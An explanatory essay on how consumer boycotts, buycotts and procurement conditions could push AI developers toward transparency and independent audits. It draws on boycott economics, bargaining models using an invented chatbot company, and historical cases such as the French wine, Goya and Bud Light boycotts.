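# Consumer boycotts and buying power as pressure on AI developers for transparency and independent certification

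## What would buyers be asking AI companies for?

Buyer pressure is the attempt to change what a company does by withholding money from it, taking that money to a rival or attaching conditions to it. Business scholars call such direct pressure "private politics" to distinguish it from pressure through law. In AI, the targets are the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their critics want them to disclose more, let independent bodies examine them and run their systems in ways that outsiders can check.

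Suppose that in December 2026 a subscriber decides to pay only for a chatbot whose maker an independent body has checked. That month's White House pledge would not help them choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that all three were among six companies that agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the September accord behind it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both comply through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is still sound.

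Subscribers have little independent evidence for choosing between AI companies that all say roughly the same thing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lets them compare companies by giving an expert panel's grades in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. But part of its evidence is a questionnaire that companies answer about themselves, so a good grade does not mean that outsiders have inspected the company. An industry body that tests advanced models before release would help more, but *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing one in mid-September. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers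 then fixed. It adds that such access usually rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of the tests and what is made public.

### What "checked" can mean

Buyers might ask for transparency, meaning that a developer discloses how it builds, tests, secures and uses its systems. For example, many developers publish a system card alongside a new model to describe its tests and known weaknesses. Readers can learn a good deal from a system card, but they have to trust the developer that it is accurate. They also have to trust companies to follow their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* addresses the problem that outsiders may not know whether a company follows its own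 framework. More disclosure would only partly solve this problem because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret.

In third-party certification, a body independent of buyer and seller formally states that a product or company meets a published standard. This is normally based on an audit, in which someone with access to non-public evidence checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. AIUC-1, for example, certifies AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). The professional body for American accountants now offers it together with the SOC 2 examination, an established check on how a service company protects data. According to Desai, the scheme includes fresh technical tests every quarter.

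A company can pass an audit and tell the public almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues accept this in exchange for auditors' access, so the board may get the full report while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Developers may also want a say over the summary. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which relays an October 2026 Reuters investigation, reports that the two companies negotiated for control over what independent evaluators could publish, citing the need to protect confidential information.

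Audits also differ in depth. The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues distinguishes four AI Assurance Levels, from audits that rely heavily on what the company supplies to audits that could rule out deliberate deception. An independent audit can also miss what matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools, with a scope apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

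Verifiable operation means running a system so that outsiders can check technical evidence of what it does. Some hardware can issue a signed statement that identifies the software it is running, a technique called remote attestation. If outsiders can also inspect that software, they can check it against a company's promise that, for example, its chatbot keeps no copy of a conversation. A certificate is a poor substitute here because it describes the system as it was when assessed. Developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

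Attestation has the opposite weakness. It establishes which program is running, but not whether that program is safe, how the company trained the model, or who can steal it. Some of what buyers most want to know may be impossible to prove technically. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses certificates for agents, gives the example of useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint.

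A developer can publish long system cards that no outsider has checked, or pass a serious audit and keep the report private. It can also prove which software is answering questions at any given minute, even if it has done no decent safety testing. A campaign that asks only for "accountability" lets a developer choose which of these to offer, and the company will probably choose the easiest.

### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

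Most products don't need an auditor, because buyers soon find out how good they are. Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities and experience qualities. A buyer can judge search qualities by inspection before paying, such as the style of a dress, but can judge experience qualities only after purchase, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, or credence attributes, which a buyer cannot judge even after using the product. The USDA Economic Research Service, the research arm of the US agriculture department, also uses tuna as an example. A shopper cannot tell by inspecting the can whether the fishing crew harmed dolphins.

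The difference matters because of what keeps sellers honest. For experience qualities, Nelson argues, the buyer's main control is the decision to buy again or not. His expression for the seller's profit can be put like this:

profit = (p − c) × I × (1 + r) − A

Here p is the price, c the cost of making one unit, I the number of first-time sales, r the probability that a first-time buyer comes back and A the cost of advertising. A false claim about taste may raise I, but it lowers r once people taste the food. Nelson concludes that buyers can rely on a claim if their believing it does not raise the seller's profit from first sales, or if the seller can make it true at no extra cost, because in either case lying would only lose repeat customers.

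In the same formula, a safety claim meets neither of Nelson's conditions. A developer that advertises its caution hopes to win customers by it, and real caution costs money. Worse, r no longer depends on whether the claim is true, because a subscriber who believed it has the same pleasant experience with the chatbot either way and renews. The only remaining deterrent to a false claim is the chance that a journalist, a court or an employee will expose it.

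Subscribers can find a chatbot's price and message limits on the website, and after some weeks of work they can tell whether it writes usable code or invents references. But they could use it for years without learning whether the developer tested the model for its ability to help with a cyberattack, how well the developer guards the model against theft, or whether its safety staff can delay a launch. Failures in these areas may also harm people who never used the product.

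"Mostly credence" is still a more accurate description than "entirely credence", because a user can see a chatbot refuse a dangerous request and a security breach may become public. Expert testers can learn more from the public product than ordinary customers can, but their view is also limited. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards.

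When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they tend to discount every seller's claims equally, so a careful seller cannot charge more for its care. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons", after the American word for a bad used car. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, only 14% of whom rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. These practitioners have money at stake and time to investigate, so a subscriber is unlikely to do better.

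There is a respectable argument that markets can solve this without certifiers, but it assumes that labels are true, which is what is in doubt. The USDA Economic Research Service illustrates the argument with a box labelled "at least three oranges". If there were four, the seller would say so, and a sceptical buyer therefore assumes three. By the same logic, buyers could treat an AI company's silence about a safety test as an admission, and companies with good results would hurry to publish them. Researchers who tested the argument found mixed results. A study of American food packaging in 1992–93, when nutrition labels were voluntary, found that nearly all salted snacks, cereals, yogurts and margarines carried them, whatever their nutritional quality, so shoppers could learn little about which product was better from the presence of a label.

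In AI, a company's silence is even harder to interpret, because the company may have something to hide or may just have cautious lawyers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a firm that documents its systems' limitations reveals its weaknesses to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids that exposure.

A credible certificate would get around the problem by turning a credence attribute into something close to a search attribute, because the buyer could read the label before paying. But the certifier's diligence would then be a credence attribute too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TrustARC, a company that claimed to verify websites' privacy policies. It often made no checks at all, and visitors could not tell this from its seal.

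### Leaving, complaining and setting terms

Buyers can press for these things in several ways. A boycott is an organised refusal to buy from a company, meant to change what it does; campaigners called one against ChatGPT in 2026. In a buycott, people buy from a company to reward its conduct. A procurement condition is a requirement a supplier must meet before an organisation will buy from it. Customers can also complain to a company while continuing to buy from it.

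The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of the choice between exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means that the customer stops buying. Voice means telling the company what is wrong in the hope that it will improve. Lowenstein (2025), writing on Hirschman, illustrates the difference with a restaurant. If a diner says that the hamburger is overcooked, the message is clear, but the waitress may ignore it. If the diner never returns, the restaurant loses money, but the owner cannot be sure that the hamburger was the reason. Customers can complain more than once, but after leaving they can no longer complain as customers. Their requests also carry more weight when they could leave.

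When someone cancels a chatbot subscription, the company can't easily tell why. The subscriber may have objected to the company's secrecy, found a cheaper rival, or stopped needing a chatbot. A boycott partly solves this problem because many people leave at once and say publicly why they left and what would bring them back. The vaguer they are about what would bring them back, the more the boycott resembles an ordinary loss of customers.

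A buycott requires more knowledge than a boycott, because buyers need to know which company deserves their money rather than just have a grievance against one. The subscriber of December 2026 couldn't tell which company that was. A procurement condition requires the seller to provide the evidence before the sale, but it needs a standard worth naming and a buyer large enough to be worth the seller's effort.

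Few individuals are that large. Free users have no payment to withhold, though their attention, data and numbers may be worth something to the company. Subscribers can cancel, usually at short notice, but they cannot negotiate the terms of service. Businesses that use the models internally or in products they sell can often negotiate a contract and ask for documents before signing. They may also have built so much around one model that changing supplier would be slow and expensive. Switching costs, which include the money, time, data and convenience a buyer loses by moving, weaken the threat to leave and give a dissatisfied customer more reason to press the company for changes.

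When a business sells a product built on another company's AI model, its customers might see a certificate for the finished product, but Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of that business is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Governments also buy AI, and can write requirements into their tenders without passing a law. Brundage and colleagues urge them to demand audits through these tenders, most strictly for health and defence.

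Whatever tactic these buyers use, its success depends on whether they can hurt an AI company enough that giving in is better for it than holding out, and whether they can tell when it has complied. Being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the other. If enough subscribers left, a company might come back in a month with an auditor's letter. The subscribers would then have to find out what the auditor had examined, what had been off limits, and whether the finding still held for the model they were about to pay for.

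## How can lost sales change what a company does?

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) models the campaign behind a boycott as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It consists of a demand, a reward if the company meets it, and harm if the company refuses. The harm can be lost sales, but activists can also criticise executives by name, stage demonstrations for the media or discourage students from working for the company.

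### How a boycott does harm

The harm from lost sales depends on how much profit the company loses, rather than how much revenue. If a customer pays $20 a month and costs $8 a month to serve, the company loses $12 a month in profit when they leave. A company that loses money on its heaviest users would gain if they left.

Customers can also hurt a company without cutting its sales much. The psychologist Monroe Friedman, in his book *Consumer Boycotts*, distinguished boycotts that try to cut sales from those that try to get critical news coverage. He found that American organisers came to rely more on news coverage over the twentieth century. The Rainforest Action Network, an American campaign group, avoids the word "boycott". According to Baron and Diermeier, the group decided it was too difficult to show companies that a campaign had hurt their sales, so it attacks their brands and reputations.

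A marketplace boycott needs a lot of customers, while a media boycott needs a story that journalists want to run. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), the sociologist Brayden King says that the typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue and that media attention best predicts whether it works.

Bad publicity can also lead investors to sell their shares, whatever they think of the campaign, if they expect lower profits or attention from politicians. Baron and Diermeier point out that this uncertainty can make it more expensive for the company to raise money. News coverage and falling share prices can then reinforce each other. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and found that continuing news coverage was associated with further falls in the target's share price, while the initial falls had a marginal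 effect on later coverage.

Staff may be embarrassed to work for a targeted company, and recruits may go elsewhere. When the Rainforest Action Network targeted the timber company Weyerhaeuser, the company used its internal newsletter to defend its forestry and keep up morale. When Greenpeace campaigned in 1995 against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, the workers' representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board publicly expressed "concern and outrage" at the plan (Baron, 2003, *Going Head to Head*).

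Rivals can take the target's customers, and some of those customers will never come back. *The Competitive Effects of Consumer Boycotts* (Haan, 2023) shows in a model that a company loses when customers boycott it but gains more when they boycott its competitor, because it then has more market power. The threat of boycotts can therefore raise companies' expected profits. Boycotts may threaten an industry less than they threaten the targeted company.

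Campaigners can also put pressure on companies that sell nothing to the public. The Rainforest Action Network wanted Boise Cascade, a timber company, to stop logging old-growth forests, so it targeted well-known businesses that bought wood products, including Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's. When these businesses agreed to stop selling old-growth products, Boise Cascade stood to lose part of its market and gave in.

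### When it pays to give in

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company concedes if its profit after conceding, plus any reward, is at least as high as its current profit minus the harm. If the reward counts as a reduction in the cost of conceding, and the harm consists of lost sales and a damaged reputation, the company gives in when:

N × m × T + R > C

N is the number of customers who leave because of the boycott, m is the monthly profit from each, and T is the number of months the company expects them to stay away if it refuses. R is the expected damage to its reputation, in money, and C is the cost of conceding.

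Suppose Larkspur, an invented chatbot company, has two million subscribers and makes a profit of $12 a month on each. Campaigners demand that it submit to an independent audit every year for three years. Fees and staff time would cost $2 million a year, and delayed launches would cost another $3 million in total, so the cost of complying, C, is $9 million. If Larkspur refuses and 100,000 subscribers leave for six months, it loses 100,000 × $12 × 6 = $7.2 million. Its managers expect the bad publicity to cost another $3 million by reducing new subscriptions and making recruiting harder. Refusing would therefore cost $10.2 million, which is more than C, so Larkspur should agree to the audits.

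The table varies the number of people who leave, how long they stay away and the cost of the demand.

| Subscribers who leave | Months away | Lost profit | Reputational damage | Cost of conceding | Larkspur's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 6 | $7.2m | $3m | $9m | Concede |
| 50,000 | 6 | $3.6m | $3m | $9m | Hold out |
| 50,000 | 12 | $7.2m | $3m | $9m | Concede |
| 100,000 | 6 | $7.2m | $3m | $20m | Hold out |
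| 240,000 | 6 | $17.3m | $3m | $20m | Concede |

A six-month boycott has to attract at least 83,334 subscribers (about 4%) for the $9 million demand, and almost 12% for the $20 million demand. If bad publicity alone cost Larkspur more than $9 million, the company should agree to the audits even if nobody cancelled.

A boycott's duration is hard to estimate because neither side fixes it in advance. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2013) models a boycott as a war of attrition, in which both sides keep losing something while each hopes the other will give up. The company loses sales, while the campaigners have to keep the public interested and organise events the media will cover. If Larkspur's managers expect the campaigners to give up after two months, they will wait, even though they would have conceded to a boycott they expected to last six.

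A company deciding whether to concede should count only the losses that conceding would prevent. Larkspur cannot recover last month's sales by agreeing to an audit today. It may not fully recover its reputation either. Egorov and Harstad assume that a boycott damages a company's reputation as soon as it starts, and that the company may recover only a fraction of that loss when the campaigners call the boycott off. If half of the 100,000 customers have switched to a rival for good, conceding would save only $3.6 million in sales, and Larkspur should hold out.

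The company can also fight back by arguing its case to customers and staff. Baron and Diermeier put the campaign's chance of success at θh / (θh + f), where h is the harm, θ is the public's sympathy for the campaign and f is how hard the company fights. If θ is 1 and f equals h, the campaign has an even chance. If f doubles, the chance falls to a third.

A company may resist a demand that would cost little to meet because it expects a more expensive one to follow. Baron and Diermeier find that campaigners make bigger demands of companies they believe will give in, so a company has a reason to appear stubborn. Some companies refuse on principle, regardless of the financial cost. When the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects, Citigroup resisted for three years, JP Morgan Chase for one and Bank of America not at all.

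Other companies change their conduct before anyone boycotts them. Baron compares this to Congress rewriting bills to avoid the American president's veto. In both cases, counting how often the threat is carried out doesn't show how much influence it has.

In Egorov and Harstad's model, campaigners keep a boycott going to make the company change its own practices when there is no regulator. If there is a regulator, they do so because it is more likely to step in during a boycott. The boycott is then likely to be shorter and to end without a concession from the company.

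### Why would anyone join?

A subscriber who wants Larkspur to accept the audits still has little reason to cancel. Their decision changes the result only if exactly 83,333 others leave. If they put the chance of that at one in 50,000 and value the audits at $500, the expected benefit of canceling is $500 ÷ 50,000, or one cent. If using another chatbot for six months would lose them $30 worth of convenience, they would have to value the audits at $1.5 million to break even.

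*The Boycott Puzzle* (John and Klein, 2003) calls this the small-agent problem. It also describes a free-rider problem, which would remain even if every cancellation made a visible difference. If the boycott succeeds, subscribers who never cancelled get an audited chatbot too, so each subscriber would rather let others cancel.

The calculation above leaves out some of the reasons people join boycotts. In *Why we Boycott* (2004), Klein, Smith and John surveyed 1,216 adults during a boycott of a European food company that was closing factories. Although 81% disapproved of the closures, only 16% said they were boycotting. People were more likely to take part if they thought boycotts work, or if taking part would make them feel better about themselves or keep them from feeling guilty. They were less likely to take part if they had bought a lot from the company, thought their own purchases were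 too small to matter, or feared the boycott would cause other workers to lose their jobs.

Guilt and self-respect get around the small-agent problem because they do not depend on the result. Someone who feels complicit in paying Larkspur gets relief from cancelling even if the company never notices. But this makes it harder for organisers to use the boycott to bargain. Someone who left to avoid complicity may not return even if Larkspur hires an auditor, and Larkspur gains nothing by conceding to people who will stay away regardless.

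People may also join a boycott more readily when they expect others to join. Boycotters in the survey guessed on average that 40% of the company's customers were taking part, while those who weren't boycotting guessed 23%. Some boycotters may have guessed high to justify a choice they had already made, however. Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018) note in *Out of Site* that participants usually cannot see how many others have joined. They built a browser extension that showed the numbers, because research on online groups suggests that visible progress encourages people. The same research suggests that low numbers at the start put people off.

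A conditional pledge is meant to overcome low participation at the start. In *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes an arrangement in which people commit to act if and only if enough others do. In *CollAction history and lessons learned*, the founder of the pledge site CollAction describes asking people whether they would act if they knew that a thousand or a million others would.

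Suppose that 1,000 Larkspur subscribers sympathise with the boycott:

- 50 will cancel whatever anyone else does.
- 150 will cancel if at least 100 others do.
- 800 will cancel if at least 500 others do.

If the organisers call a boycott, 50 people leave and everyone else waits, even though all 1,000 would prefer to leave together. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) traces this kind of model, in which people join as the group reaches their individual thresholds, to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling. The organisers could instead collect pledges to cancel that bind only if 600 people sign. All 1,000 could then sign safely, because nobody would have to cancel unless enough others did too.

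The pledge removes the fear of leaving alone, but not the temptation to free ride. If all 1,000 are expected to sign and the threshold is 600, any one of them could stay out and the boycott would still go ahead. A threshold of 1,000 would make every signature necessary, but one refusal would stop the boycott. Tabarrok's "dominant" version pays the people who signed if the pledge falls short. With a payment of $5 each and a threshold of 600, the organisers would risk at most 599 × $5 = $2,995. The payment makes signing more attractive to anyone who expects the pledge to fail, but someone who is confident it will succeed can still leave the boycotting to others.

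Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. A crowdfunding site can collect money in advance and return it if the project misses its target, but boycott organisers cannot collect cancellations in advance. Signers may forget to cancel, or quietly subscribe again a week later. To put real pressure on Larkspur, the organisers would also need a threshold much higher than 600, since 83,334 people would have to actually leave. They can only guess at that figure because Larkspur's managers know the cost of conceding better than they do.

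### Which boycotts have the best chance?

A boycott of one company is easier to join than a boycott of an industry. Baron and Diermeier note that a motorist can easily avoid one oil company, but avoiding all of them means giving up petrol. Participants also need to recognise what to avoid. The Rainforest Action Network targeted Ford rather than General Motors partly because Ford had one prominent brand, while General Motors sold cars under many names.

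For a boycott to work, the target's customers need an alternative. Egorov and Harstad argue in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive* (2018), a post for the LSE's American politics blog, that close substitutes make it easy to persuade customers to leave. They add that competitive companies suffer more because their margins are thin. This is less certain because a company with thin margins has less money to withstand a boycott but may also lose less profit on each customer. Low switching costs certainly help recruit boycotters. When Li and colleagues tested their browser extension, which hid or flagged boycotted companies in search results, some participants chose to exempt Amazon.

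When customers can switch easily, the threat of a boycott can be more powerful than the boycott itself. An AI developer can prevent permanent losses by conceding before anyone leaves. Once customers have moved their files and habits to a rival, conceding may win few of them back. Organisers therefore have a reason to state their terms before they ask people to cancel.

Those terms should include a believable promise that customers will return. Baron and Diermeier argue that campaigners must be able to commit to stopping when the company complies, and that an established group has an incentive to keep that commitment because it wants the next company to believe it. A boycott that spread through a hashtag may have no one with the authority to end it. Even if Larkspur agreed to every demand on the original list, the boycott might continue if half the participants had never read the list.

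Both sides also need to see whether the company has complied. Otherwise customers may return too early or stay away after the company has done what they asked. Anyone could see whether Shell sank the Brent Spar. Home Depot's promise was harder to check, so the Rainforest Action Network trained volunteers to walk the aisles and distinguish old-growth lumber from younger wood. Citigroup's lending was even harder for outsiders to observe, and the bank agreed to send the group confidential data every quarter.

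A boycott can meet all these conditions even if its demand is bad. Greenpeace estimated that the Brent Spar held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, against Shell's estimate of about 100 tons, and later apologised for the error. Baron reports that some scientists thought disposal on land was riskier for the environment than sinking the platform. Greenpeace won because the public was angry and could easily buy petrol elsewhere.

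### Asking for a certificate or the end of a contract

Suppose the campaigners drop their demand for audits and instead ask Larkspur to end a contract with a police force. Ending the contract would be cheaper than the $9 million audits if it would bring in another $4 million in profit, but would cost more than three times as much as the audits if it would bring in $30 million. The managers can estimate this loss fairly well, though they may also worry that other customers will wonder whether their contracts will be next. The public can see the contract end, but a rival may take it over the next day, in which case the campaign will have changed little except which company does the work.

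The cost of certification is harder to predict because it depends on what the auditors find. Suppose Larkspur has been careless, and its managers see a 40% chance that an audit will uncover a problem that costs $25 million to fix. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of conceding, for a total of $19 million. Holding out against a boycott of 100,000 people costs only $10.2 million, so the boycott fails. A more careful company might put the chance at 4%, which would add only $1 million. Its expected cost of conceding would be $10 million, slightly less than the cost of holding out, so it would agree, although Larkspur needs the audit more.

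If a certificate attracts new customers or reassures business clients, the extra profit reduces the cost of conceding. Cancelling a contract may not bring that benefit. A company that has accepted audits also has a reason to want its competitors to pay for them too. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network, its chief executive offered to call the heads of Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase to urge similar changes, and the group accepted.

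Larkspur can also reduce the cost by choosing an easier certificate, unless the campaigners have named the standard and who may assess it. It might pay $500,000 for a narrow review that leaves out its riskiest systems, then announce that it has passed an independent audit. If subscribers cannot tell this review from the audit they asked for, they will come back, and Larkspur will have spent $500,000 to end a $10.2 million boycott.

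## How often have consumer boycotts worked?

About one prominent boycott in four has won something from its target. Monroe Friedman examined 90 American boycotts from 1970 to 1980 and judged 24 of them (27%) at least partly successful. Brayden King studied boycotts reported in national newspapers from 1990 to 2005, and about 25% of them produced a concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

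A boycott can count as having "won something" even when the company concedes little. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called for a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement that showed an African American man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. As King recounts, Toyota withdrew the advertisement and said it would increase its spending with minority-owned businesses by 35%. In 1997 a Hispanic media group boycotted Disney over its record of hiring Latino executives, and ended the campaign when Disney said it would promote eight Latinos to top posts. Neither company had to give up a product or a line of business. It is also hard to know how much of this the companies would have done without the boycotts.

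Many companies try to repair their image without conceding. McDonnell and King, who studied 221 boycotts from the same years, describe how companies publicise their good works, which dilutes the accusation without answering it. An AI company might respond to a boycott over secrecy by announcing a grant for safety research.

### The boycotts nobody counted

These success rates cover only boycotts that journalists noticed. King's assistants searched five national newspapers and found 133 boycotts in sixteen years. Yet Holmes Report's *Boycotts Contest or Cave* (1992) cites an expert's estimate that more than 300 organised boycotts of American corporations were under way at any given time. Most of the unreported boycotts probably failed, since a company is unlikely to worry about a boycott that nobody has heard of.

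The effect on the success rate could be large. A quarter of 133 is about 33 successes. Suppose campaigners called another 867 boycotts that the newspapers ignored, for a total of 1,000. The true success rate would be 3.3% if none of the ignored boycotts succeeded, and 12% if one in ten did. Nobody knows the real number, so 25% is best read as the success rate of boycotts that got into a national newspaper.

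Some errors have the opposite effect. Companies that give in to private threats are never counted, and newspapers sometimes report boycotts that did not happen. Garrett (1987), in *Strategic Guidelines for Responding to Consumer Boycotts*, started with 38 reported boycotts. He could not trace the organisers of five, and in three other cases both the managers and the supposed leaders told him there had been no boycott.

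*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that media attention best predicts whether a boycott works, and that the link was stronger for companies whose reputation had recently declined. Coverage may well cause concessions, but reporters also prefer to write about boycotts that look strong, and those boycotts might have won with less publicity.

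### Do share prices fall?

Researchers rarely have a company's sales records, so many use its share price instead. They estimate how much the price would normally have moved with the market and subtract this from how much it did move to get the abnormal return. If a company's shares usually rise 1% when the market rises 1%, but rise only 0.5% on the day of a boycott, the abnormal return is minus 0.5%.

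Studies disagree on whether boycotts lower the target's share price. In 1986, Stephen Pruitt and Monroe Friedman examined 21 boycotts and found that the targets lost an average of more than $120 million in market value over the two months after the announcement. In 1997, Paul Sergius Koku, Aigbe Akhigbe and Thomas Springer found that the targets' shares rose slightly on average. In King's larger sample of 177 targets, shares returned an average of 0.46% less than expected over two days, and Tomlin (2019) also found a significant average loss across 125 American boycotts from 1978 to 2017. But *On the effectiveness of consumer boycotts organized through the internet* (Koku, 2012) found no significant share-price reaction to 63 boycotts that individuals had launched online.

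Chance could account for much of this disagreement. In King's sample, the abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, about eight times the average fall of 0.46%. With that much scatter, the standard error is about 0.8 points for a study of 21 boycotts and about 0.45 points for a study of 63. A real average fall of that size could easily look like no effect, or even a gain, in such a study.

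Some of the falls in share prices are also brief. Pruitt, Wei and White (1988) studied 16 union boycotts from 1973 to 1986 in *The Impact of Union-Sponsored Boycotts on the Stock Prices of Target Firms*. The targets' shares lost 2.33% over ten trading days around the announcement, or almost $40 million for the average company, and then regained 2.02% over the next fifteen. Investors seem to have concluded that the boycotts would do no lasting damage.

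King linked continuing news coverage to further falls, which grew by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points with each article that had already appeared about a boycott. Few boycotts stayed in the news, however, and the average one received fewer than one further article after its announcement.

A fall in the share price does not show that customers left. King also studied protests against companies with the sociologist Sarah Soule. In BYU News' *BYU study stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, he says that adding a boycott did not seem to make a protest more effective, and concludes that investors were reacting to information about the company rather than to an immediate loss of revenue.

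### French wine and cottage cheese

Even with sales data, researchers disagree about whether customers left during a boycott. In early 2003 American commentators and politicians called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. *Consumer Boycotts* (Chavis and Leslie, 2006) used weekly supermarket sales in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego to estimate that the boycott cut the volume of French wine sold by 13% over six months and by 26% at its peak, nine weeks after the first news reports. After about six months sales were back to within 5% of their expected level.

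Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found that the boycott had no effect on French wine's share of revenue. They had data on nearly 4,700 brands across the United States, 923 of them French. French wine's share fell from 3.11% in the sixteen weeks before the boycott to 2.55% during it. But Americans buy a lot of French wine, including champagne, between November and January, so its share would normally fall in February. Its share had also been declining for some time. Once they allowed for both patterns, the apparent effect of the boycott disappeared.

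This is a serious objection to a simple before-and-after comparison, but Chavis and Leslie compared the boycott weeks with the same weeks a year earlier, which removes most of the holiday effect, though not the long decline. When they later let each country's wine follow its own trend, this method gave a fall of only 5%. Their figure of 13% comes from a more elaborate model that allows for holidays and trends, and in which the boycott grows and fades with newspaper coverage. Ashenfelter and colleagues did not test that model. But Chavis and Leslie's graph shows that sales of Californian, Italian and Spanish wine also dropped in March 2003, which a boycott of France cannot explain. The most plausible reading is a modest fall that was over within months.

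The boycott of French wine had clear reasons to fade. Ashenfelter and colleagues counted 80 American newspaper pieces that mentioned it in March 2003 and only ten in June. By then the invasion of Iraq was over, and winemakers had never been able to change French foreign policy. Friedman called a boycott like this a surrogate boycott, because the target stands in for someone the boycotters cannot reach.

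In June 2011, Israeli shoppers had a more suitable target in cottage cheese, a staple whose price had risen steeply since the government lifted price controls in 2006. Organisers on Facebook asked people to stop buying it until it became cheaper, and about 100,000 signed up within weeks. The economists Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel estimated in *Consumers' Activism* (2017) that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. The dairies cut their prices almost immediately, from about seven shekels a tub to under six, and prices were still low six years later.

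The boycott was short, so something else must have kept the price down. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel found that shoppers became more sensitive to price afterwards and readier to switch brands. But the dairies charged even less than a profit-maximising company would have charged such shoppers. The economists suggest that the dairies feared new regulation, a boycott of their other products and possibly class-action lawsuits. The government had already begun to examine competition in the food industry.

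American housewives boycotted shops over food prices at various times in the twentieth century. Friedman (1995), in *American consumer boycotts in response to rising food prices*, found that these improvised campaigns affected prices only temporarily. Once a boycott ends, a shop that doesn't expect another can raise its prices again.

### Goya and Bud Light

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, an American company that sells beans and other Latin American foods, praised President Trump at the White House. Calls for a boycott spread quickly, and Trump's supporters answered with a buycott. Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022) that posts supporting the boycott dominated social media, but Goya's sales rose by 22%.

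The increase in Goya's sales came largely from Republican areas, where many of the buyers were new to the brand. It vanished within three weeks, perhaps because people who had bought the products to make a political point did not necessarily want more of them. The researchers found no matching fall in Democratic areas or among Latino customers, who were Goya's core market. An estimate based on Twitter would have predicted a fall in sales, when sales actually rose for a short time.

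Bud Light was a very different case. In April 2023 the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer in an Instagram video, and conservatives called for a boycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu estimated that sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same period of earlier years. Sales had already been declining slowly, so the boycott did not cause the whole drop, but they fell suddenly in April. Modelo Especial soon overtook Bud Light as America's best-selling beer. The brewer's third-quarter revenue in America was still down 13.5% from the previous year, and many of the lost drinkers had not returned a year later.

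The Bud Light boycott lasted when others faded partly because switching was easy and visible. A drinker could find Coors Light or Miller Lite in the same fridge at about the same price, and friends could see which can he was holding. More importantly, many of Bud Light's regular customers shared the boycotters' politics, whereas many of Goya's critics rarely bought its beans. Once drinkers were used to another light beer, they had no particular reason to switch back.

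The boycott was much less successful as a way to bargain. No organisation spoke for the boycotters, and they never agreed on what would bring them back. The brewer put two marketing executives on leave, and its American chief executive issued a conciliatory statement. This response angered gay and transgender groups without winning back the conservatives. Other companies presumably learned from the episode, but the brewer had little left to gain by conceding.

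### Who else was pushing?

The best-known boycotts are poor evidence of what boycotts can do alone. In 1791, after the House of Commons rejected a bill to abolish the slave trade, British campaigners urged people to give up sugar grown by enslaved workers in the West Indies. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people did so. Women, who could not vote, often made the decision for their household.

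The sugar abstention connected families' shopping to slavery overseas, and it recruited people to a movement that sent hundreds of petitions to Parliament in 1792. It is harder to show that it hurt the planters. In August 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, began a revolt that cut the world's supply of sugar and raised its price. Parliament did not abolish the British slave trade until 1807, long after the abstention had faded, and did not pass the act that ended slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

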